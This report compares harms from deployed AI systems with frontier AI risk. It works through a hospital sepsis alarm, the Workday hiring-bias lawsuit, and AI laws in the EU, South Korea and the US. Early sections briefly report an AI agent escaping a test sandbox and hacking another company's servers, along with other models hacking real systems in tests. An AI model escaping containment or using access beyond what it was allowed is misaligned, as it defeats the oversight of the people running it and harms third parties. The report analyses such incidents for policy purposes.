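# Harms from AI Already in Use and Risks from Frontier AI: Can One Framework Cover Both?

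## The two kinds of harm and what "one framework" could mean

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) deal with two broad kinds of harm. Systems already in use sometimes fail outside the conditions their makers built them for, treat groups of people unequally, or make jobs worse. With the most capable models, the worry is that people will misuse them or lose control of them, with very large consequences. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for policymakers from the Institute for Law & AI. The press tends to call all of it "AI legislation", whether a bill deals with biased decisions or loss of control.

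Suppose a woman applies for an office job through an employer's website. Software scores her CV below a cut-off, nobody at the company opens it, and she gets a form email rejecting her. She may never learn that software made the decision, and even if she does, she cannot tell whether the score reflected her experience or something that correlates with her age.

In July 2026, an AI agent escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and hacked into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks and operates computers on its own. Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

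Should the same law deal with both? The applicant lost one chance at one job, and her case matters to the public mainly because the same software may have rejected thousands of people. The intrusion was a single attack on one company, and much of its importance lies in how much worse it would have been with a more capable agent or a more sensitive target. Whether one law could cover both cases depends on how fundamental these differences are and on what "one law" means, which people who argue about it often leave vague.

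### Harm from systems in ordinary use

Deployed-system harm is harm that an AI system causes in ordinary use, such as a wrong alert, an unfair rejection or a worse job. It requires no attacker, and often the system is doing roughly what its owner installed it to do.

One source of such harm is brittleness, the tendency of a system that performs well in testing to fail when conditions change in ways a person would handle. A doctor who moves to a new hospital soon adjusts to its older patients and different record-keeping. Software trained on the first hospital's records may not adjust when it is used at the new one, and its scores can become unreliable without any visible fault.

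Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system unjustifiably treats a protected group worse than others or produces worse outcomes for it. The Institute for Law & AI explains that bias can enter through unrepresentative training data, social prejudice reflected in the data, or the objective that developers set. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as unjustified. Researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and many are incompatible, so a system can satisfy one and fail another.

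Job quality includes pay, pace, safety, autonomy, predictability and the worker's chance to contest decisions. AI can lower it without eliminating any jobs, usually through algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers. People debating automation can easily overlook this harm because they usually worry about job loss.

### Harm from frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Frontier risk is the risk that such a model's capabilities lead to very large harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control.

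*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. The definition uses "could" because many of the precautions the paper proposes, such as risk assessment before release, have to happen before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. It excludes narrow systems, even potentially lethal ones such as a program that searches for toxic molecules, because more targeted rules may suit those better.

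Anderljung and colleagues' examples of dangerous capabilities are helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, hacking on a potentially catastrophic scale, and evading human control through deception. In 2023 they judged that no deployed model yet appeared to have capabilities of that severity. The July 2026 break-in involved hacking and an escape from limits that people had set. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. None of these incidents came near the scale that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind, which was significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society worldwide. The incidents are good evidence about capability and weak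 containment, but they provide much less evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

Writers on AI policy have often called the two kinds of harm "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that these labels conflate four separate things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Labels that refer only to time misdescribe both the break-in and biased hiring software. The break-in came from a very advanced system, yet its effects were immediate and certain. Biased hiring software can run on much older technology, and its effects may last for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise the possibility that injustices from current systems could have irreversible consequences for inequality.

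The labels have also led people to talk past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. They actually disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible today.

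"Deployed-system harm" and "frontier risk" describe the source of a problem without specifying when it happens, how certain it is or how large it is. The terms overlap somewhat, since a frontier model in ordinary use can give a wrong answer like any other system. One term refers to a harm and the other to a risk. This difference matches the evidence, which consists largely of measured failures for deployed systems and of tests, incidents and forecasts for frontier models.

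### Who is responsible, and what triggers a rule

The developer builds a model or system, and the deployer uses it on or for other people. In the hiring example, a software vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "provider" for roughly the developer's role. Under the Act's definition, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* page, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and brings it to market under their own name. A firm that commissions hiring software and sells it under its own brand is a provider, even if it wrote none of the code. One company can also hold both roles, as OpenAI did in July 2026, when it was running its own agents in its own tests and the harm involved no outside deployer.

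The same general-purpose model can contribute to both kinds of harm. The Act defines such a model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks and to be built into many downstream systems. The European Commission notes in its guidance that an AI agent will typically contain at least one such model. The agent as a whole counts as an AI system. A recruitment firm could build a CV-ranking tool on the same model that drives a hacking agent, although many hiring tools use narrower predictive algorithms. The model's developer can test in advance whether it is able to break into servers, but cannot easily tell whether one employer's use of it disadvantages older applicants, because that depends on the job, the applicant pool and the cut-off.

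Lawmakers can therefore choose what triggers a rule. A use-based rule applies because of what people use an AI system for, such as hiring or credit. South Korea's AI Basic Act contains such a rule. It defines "high-impact AI" as systems that can significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in a listed area, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The listed areas include drinking water, medical devices, student assessment, and judgments about individuals such as employment and loan assessments.

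A model-based rule applies because of a model's properties, such as its capability or the amount of computation used to train it, regardless of what anyone later does with the model.

Use-based and model-based rules each miss cases that the other covers. A use-based rule on hiring protects the rejected applicant whether the software behind the decision is a frontier model or a simple formula. It doesn't cover an agent that attacks a stranger's servers during a test, because nobody was using the agent for a listed purpose. A model-based rule can apply to the developer before release. The Institute for Law & AI notes that testing at this level can catch flaws in a base model that applications built on it could otherwise inherit. It also notes that model-level rules are blunt, because whether a capability does harm usually depends on context, and the people who know the context are further down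 the chain. Even a model-based rule may not cover every model before release. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model, for example, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The most common trigger for model-based rules is training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose what EU law calls systemic risk. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than 300 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips at full speed would take under twelve days. The Korean statute also measures cumulative computation, although the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic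 Act*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes its threshold as operations per second.

Legislators like this number because developers and officials can measure it, and can often estimate it before training begins. But it is only a proxy for capability, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models assumed that its duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. Efficiency gains create the opposite problem, because a model that needs less computation to become dangerous can stay below the threshold. The Act lets the Commission respond by amending the threshold or designating models that fall below it.

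### Four senses of "one framework"

"One framework" can mean a single statute that covers both deployed-system harm and frontier risk. It can also mean a single regulator that supervises both the vendor of hiring software and the developer of a frontier model. A more demanding sense is a single test of serious risk that determines which systems carry the heavy duties. Finally, it can mean a shared set of legal tools, such as incident reports, audits and liability, that officials and courts use for both kinds of harm, however many statutes there are.

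A country can have some of these without the others. South Korea has one statute, in force since 22 January 2026, and mostly one regulator. The Ministry of Science and ICT implements the law, according to the US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Companies whose systems exceed the computation threshold must send the ministry their risk assessment results, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025).

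South Korea lacks a single test. High-impact AI qualifies by its area of use, while large-scale advanced AI must be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. A small hiring tool could therefore meet only the first test, and a frontier model that nobody applies in a listed area could meet only the second. A system that meets both has two sets of duties, as the Stimson Center observes. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the law took effect, the government believed that no model in the world yet met the test for advanced systems.

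The EU's wording shows why a single test is hard to write. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which fits a rejected applicant and a cyberattack equally well. But this definition gives no way to weigh a small harm that happens every day against an enormous one that may never happen. The code of practice for the most advanced models leaves a similar gap. Its list of risk types includes fundamental rights, with non-discrimination as an example. But the only risks developers must always assess, according to CSET's summary, are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Developers have to identify any others themselves.

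Shared tools are easier to find. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" includes both serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of the law that protects fundamental rights, so one reporting form could serve for both. Older, more general law can also apply to both kinds of harm. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in, Boone reported, the complaint called the company a "public nuisance", using a doctrine that long predates AI. The case is still pending, so it is evidence that the doctrine is available, but not yet that it works.

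Distinguishing the four senses also helps in judging arguments. The Institute for Law & AI warns lawmakers not to assume that one omnibus AI bill will be enough, and expects that they will need many bills for many harms. That is an argument against a single statute, but it leaves open whether one agency should enforce the many bills or whether they should share a reporting system.

Researchers and campaigners have long disagreed about which kind of harm deserves priority. Some who study present-day systems regard talk of extreme risk as a distraction from real problems, while some who study extreme risk think it far outweighs everything else. Others see no need to choose. Anderljung and colleagues argued for frontier regulation but also called for urgent action on current systems, and they described their proposals as a complement to that action.

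This report first examines four cases. The first, a hospital alarm that missed most cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, illustrates brittleness. The second, automated hiring and the lawsuit against the software company Workday, concerns algorithmic discrimination. The third, pay and dismissal by algorithm on ride-hailing platforms, concerns job quality. The fourth, the July 2026 break-in, is the frontier case. The report then compares the causes of the four cases before turning to the laws. The EU and South Korea each cover both kinds of harm in one statute, while the United States has separate laws for each.

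## Brittleness: a hospital alarm that missed most cases of sepsis

Sepsis damages the body's organs, and about one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often recognise sepsis late because many other illnesses share its early signs. A program that monitored every patient's record and raised an alarm a few hours ahead would be very useful.

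Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released such a program in 2018. The Epic Sepsis Model was a penalised logistic regression, a formula that added up weighted entries from a patient's record. It produced a new score between 0 and 100 several times an hour and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold their hospital had chosen. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had built it on data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations.

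Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone published an independent test of it. It came with Epic's medical record software, which more than half of US hospitals already had. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Transparency*, a teaching case from the University of Texas, Epic also paid hospitals to adopt the model.

### The test at Michigan

Karandeep Singh, a physician at the University of Michigan, chaired the committee that oversaw machine learning in the university's health system. He became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how well their tools worked, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, and published the results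 in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021.

Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of the hospital stays. Epic's model raised alerts on 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Its area under the curve was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

The area under the curve measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model would get 1, and tossing a coin would get 0.5. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are correct.

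At Michigan's rates, about 66 of every 1,000 hospital stays involve sepsis. With a sensitivity of 33%, the model catches 22 of those cases and misses 44. It raises alerts on 180 patients, 158 of whom don't have sepsis, so its precision is 12%, or about one correct alert in eight. Choosing 180 patients at random would catch about 12 cases, so the model catches slightly less than twice as many as chance would. Its precision is low in large part because sepsis is rare. Even if the 180 alerts included all 66 cases, nearly two in three would be false.

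This means that seven of every eight patients the alarm flags don't have sepsis. People who have dismissed dozens of false alarms begin to dismiss true ones too, which clinicians call alert fatigue. Every check also takes time away from another patient.

Some alerts did give staff new information. The model flagged 183 patients, 7% of all those with sepsis, whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. In its reply to the study, Epic said that a hospital might otherwise have missed these patients. The model flagged about 38 patients for each of these 183.

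Epic also objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold that would suit a rapid-response team but not ordinary doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. The objection doesn't affect the area under the curve of 0.63, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

### Why the developer's tests looked better

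Epic and Michigan reported different figures partly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign in different ways, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. Singh told the university that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients. To that extent, the model had never done what hospitals wanted, at Michigan or anywhere else.

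Moving the model to new hospitals also caused problems. Training fits a model to the patients and working habits in its training data, and the model can be less accurate where these differ. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. A study of nine hospitals found that the Epic model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

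Conditions can also change within a hospital. When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, hospitals cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan's nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The rise shows how quickly a change in patients can add to the workload of busy staff. It does not prove that the model had got worse, because the study did not measure accuracy and sicker patients should trigger more alerts.

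The third mechanism is shortcut learning, in which a model learns a pattern that works in the training data but does not help with the real task. Training favours any pattern that predicts the right label, even one that has little to do with the disease. The Epic model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection.

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The orders enter the record and raise the model's score, and an alert appears at half past two. At three o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The usual scoring method counts the alert as half an hour's warning, although the doctor was already treating the patient by then. Researchers call this label leakage.

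Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's apparent skill depended on such timing. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
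| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the last measure, the model ranked patients no better than chance. This matters because in 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

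Label leakage does not explain the whole drop, because records also contain less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but the Epic model's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. The difference suggests that the Epic model relied partly on the doctors' own suspicions.

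### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the formula with a larger model made of decision trees, and the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition. Hospitals can also train it on their own patients' data.

The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. When they counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90, so Epic seems to have largely fixed the fault that Kamran and colleagues measured.

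Most of the new version's alerts are still false. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were right. Those thresholds ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that a locally trained copy in the Mass General Brigham hospitals scored from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

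Measured accuracy also depends on the method of scoring. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local training at three hospitals near Boston. When they used each patient's highest score, as most studies do, the area under the curve was 0.86. When they checked the scores hour by hour against what happened in the following eight hours, which is closer to what clinicians experience, it fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

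Accuracy is also only one factor in whether patients benefit. Doctors at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised study in their emergency department in which doctors and pharmacists could see the warnings. MetroHealth reported that flagged patients whose warnings were visible to staff got antibiotics sooner and, on average, spent more days alive and out of hospital than flagged patients who received usual care. The study came out months before Epic released the second version, so the staff were evidently using the original. A model that ranks patients poorly may still help if it prompts a quick check at the right moment. However, this study covered only one hospital system, and the 2026 study of four health systems was not designed to measure effects on deaths.

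The 2021 Michigan results therefore come from an old version, but some hospitals still use it. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version and that more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Brittleness in language models

Language models can also do much worse in use than in tests. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK ten medical scenarios and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group did not use these chatbots.

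The models performed well when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. But people using them chose the right course of action no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying the condition, according to a summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024). In 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers, Nature Asia (2026) reported.

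A written test question contains everything needed to answer it, but someone with a sudden headache may not know which details matter, and a good doctor would ask. Today's models are much stronger than the three in the study, so its results may not hold for them. But some of the failures arose from the conversation rather than from a lack of medical knowledge, so better scores on medical exams alone would not show that the problem has gone.

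Invented legal citations are a simpler failure. A language model generates text that is likely to follow the text before it, and legal citations have such a regular form that a false one looks real. A lawyer who cannot remember a case will normally look it up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, a lawyer had relied on cases that ChatGPT made up.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a legal software company. One US court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's legal fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. These counts don't give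 an error rate, because they also rise when more lawyers use AI and when judges check more carefully. Legal research tools that look up sources before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess when they lack the knowledge to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics and let models decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, which also include partial answers and refusals.

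Hallucination rates differed widely between leading models in autumn 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, with 79% of questions right, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, so its hallucination rate was far higher than Gemini's. A model that knows little can still have a low rate if it declines to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%.

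Models have nevertheless improved a great deal on this test. When it was new in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score on the original questions later reached 44. Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The best score on the harder set is now 67.

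Developers also publish their own figures, which outsiders can find hard to interpret. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%. About three hours later it changed the figure to 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI described such changes as fixes that gave its best estimates.

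### Who could have found the fault, and who had to look

Epic could have found the fault in the sepsis model before selling it. Kamran and colleagues checked for it using only the model's scores and the times of doctors' orders, and a developer with hospital data could have done the same. Hospitals could have tested the model silently on their own patients before turning on the alerts, as Mass General Brigham did with the second version. Wong and colleagues (2026) note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them locally.

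Doctors and nurses could not easily tell that the alarm was missing most cases. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from that how a model performs across a whole hospital. Outside researchers had little public information about the model's performance.

US law required very little checking of the sepsis model. The model did not need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. There was also no formal system for monitoring its performance across hospitals and no central place to report when it failed a patient.

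Part of the reason is the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, and it must give its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. The law relies on that professional to catch mistakes, which is a weak safeguard when the score comes from a proprietary formula and the decision is urgent.

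In its 2022 guidance, the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions falls outside the exemption, and it defended that position in January 2025. The revised guidance of 6 January 2026, described in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), removed most of the wording about time-critical decisions, although it survives in at least one place, according to the National Law Review. The FDA's examples of software that remains a device still include time-critical sepsis alerts, as the CITI Program notes. A new sepsis alarm would therefore probably count as a device, which in the European Union could also bring it under the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The first AI sepsis tool that the FDA cleared, in 2024, came from a different company.

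Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives medical recommendations directly to patients also counts as a device. But whether US law treats a product as a device depends largely on the maker's intended use. A company that sells a symptom checker is clearly offering medical software, while the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that it is not, even if many people ask the chatbot about their symptoms.

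## Bias: automated hiring and the case against Workday

Researchers could count the sepsis cases that Epic's alarm missed because hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis, but an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Screening software can therefore repeat a mistake for years without anyone at the company noticing, and each applicant sees only her own rejections.

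### How software ranks applicants

Workday, a large American supplier of personnel software, sells a fairly simple tool called Candidate Skills Match. It extracts skills from the job posting and the applicant's CV, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) quotes this description from Workday. Some newer tools use language models to turn the CV and the posting into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and rank CVs by how close the two lists are. Others ask a chatbot to score each CV. Recruiters may then read from the top of the ranking only until they have enough candidates, so that nobody looks at the low-ranked CVs even though the software has formally rejected no one.

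Bias can enter through the labels, which are the past outcomes a model learns to predict. If the label is whether a person was hired, the model learns the habits of earlier recruiters along with whatever they knew about good candidates. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that Amazon abandoned a tool trained on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, after the tool had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

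Deleting race, sex and age from the data doesn't solve this, because a model can use other entries as stand-ins, or proxies, for them. A graduation year reveals an applicant's approximate age. A postcode or the name of a college may indicate race, and a gap in employment may reflect an illness.

A model can also make more mistakes about one group than another. If few people in the training data had returned to work after a long break, the data contain little evidence about which of them did well, and the model may rank similar applicants inaccurately. Personality tests can have a similar effect when a health condition changes a person's answers but not their ability to do the job.

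Finally, developers have to choose what to predict, and the choice can matter more than the accuracy of the prediction. They can't directly measure whether someone is a good employee, so they use a proxy such as a manager's rating or how long the person stayed. If a company's managers have been driving out people from one group, and the company hires by predicting who will stay for two years, it may reject applicants from that group.

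### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and his CV gives 1995 as his graduation year. In February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that employers had rejected him every time. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Another was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing much the same work as a contractor.

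Mobley did not sue any of the employers, so the first legal question was whether he could sue their software supplier. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but allowed him to amend it. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), Lin found that his experience alone was not enough to show a broad disparity, and that it was unclear whose use of the tools he was challenging.

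The amended complaint partly survived Workday's motion to dismiss. US discrimination law covers employers and also "any agent" of an employer. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants, even if software performs that function. As Mobley described them, Workday's tools took part in deciding whom to hire. A spreadsheet does not, so its maker would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40.

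Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that employers who didn't know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination; if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. The example shows why it matters for the law to reach developers as well as deployers, since only the developer here knows what the tool does.

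Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that its tools had unequal effects would not show that Workday intended them. The disparate impact claims survived. Under this theory, a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody meant it to. A plaintiff has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the disparity.

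In May 2025 Lin certified the age claim as a nationwide collective action, which people must choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from September 2020 onwards and were allegedly denied a recommendation. The certification was preliminary, though news coverage sometimes treated it as a verdict on the software. At this stage the District Court applied a standard close to plausibility, and the only consequence was that potential members received notice of the case. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

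On 6 March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, as HR Dive (2026) noted. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), so a higher court could still end the age claim after years of litigation.

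In June, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a company running hiring tools from California may therefore be subject to the state's law even when the applicants live elsewhere. Lin also allowed a cancer survivor's claim that hiring tools can infer illness from patterns such as medical leave.

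On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify broader classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the court to break up the age collective. It argues that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", that each customer turns on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

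No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone. The 2024 ruling accepted Mobley's allegations as true, as judges must at that stage, so it did not settle whether employers delegated decisions to Workday. The evidence on impact is also thin so far. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the filings, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it.

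The plaintiffs can't easily fill these gaps. Workday has tested its tools for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data, because Workday's lawyers selected it and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because Workday has no right to obtain them on demand. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) advises companies to put their bias testing under the direction of lawyers to keep it privileged. The advice is sensible for companies, but following it may keep the best evidence about a tool from the people the tool affects.

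One applicant's 100 rejections are not enough to show bias. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026), the plaintiffs say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, roughly one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would get no offer. But real chances vary a great deal, and among so many applicants there must be many who failed 100 times without any bias because they applied for unsuitable or very popular jobs. Mobley's record was a good enough reason to let the case proceed, but only data on whole groups can settle it.

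### The four-fifths rule

The usual first test of such data in the United States is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in guidelines in 1978. It compares the share of applicants selected from each group. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines apply the rule to race, sex and ethnic group, but not to age.

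Suppose software puts forward 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%. The women's rate is about 73% of the men's, so the software fails the four-fifths test. It would have passed if it had put forward six more women, since 72 of 300 is 24%, exactly four-fifths of 30%.

The rule is only a rough guide. A small firm that advances three of ten men and two of ten women fails with a ratio of 0.67, though a single applicant accounts for the difference. A large employer that advances 30% of men and 25% of women passes with a ratio of 0.83. If it has 100,000 applicants of each sex, it advances 5,000 fewer women than men, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain. The guidelines allow for both situations by letting agencies consider sample size and statistical significance.

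A tool that fails the test can still be lawful. An employer can defend a practice that disadvantages a racial group or one sex by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked equally well. In age cases the employer only needs to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity.

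### Audits of language models

Because vendors' data is hard to obtain, researchers have mostly tested language models directly. They take real or realistic CVs, change only the name or another sign of identity, and see whether the ranking changes.

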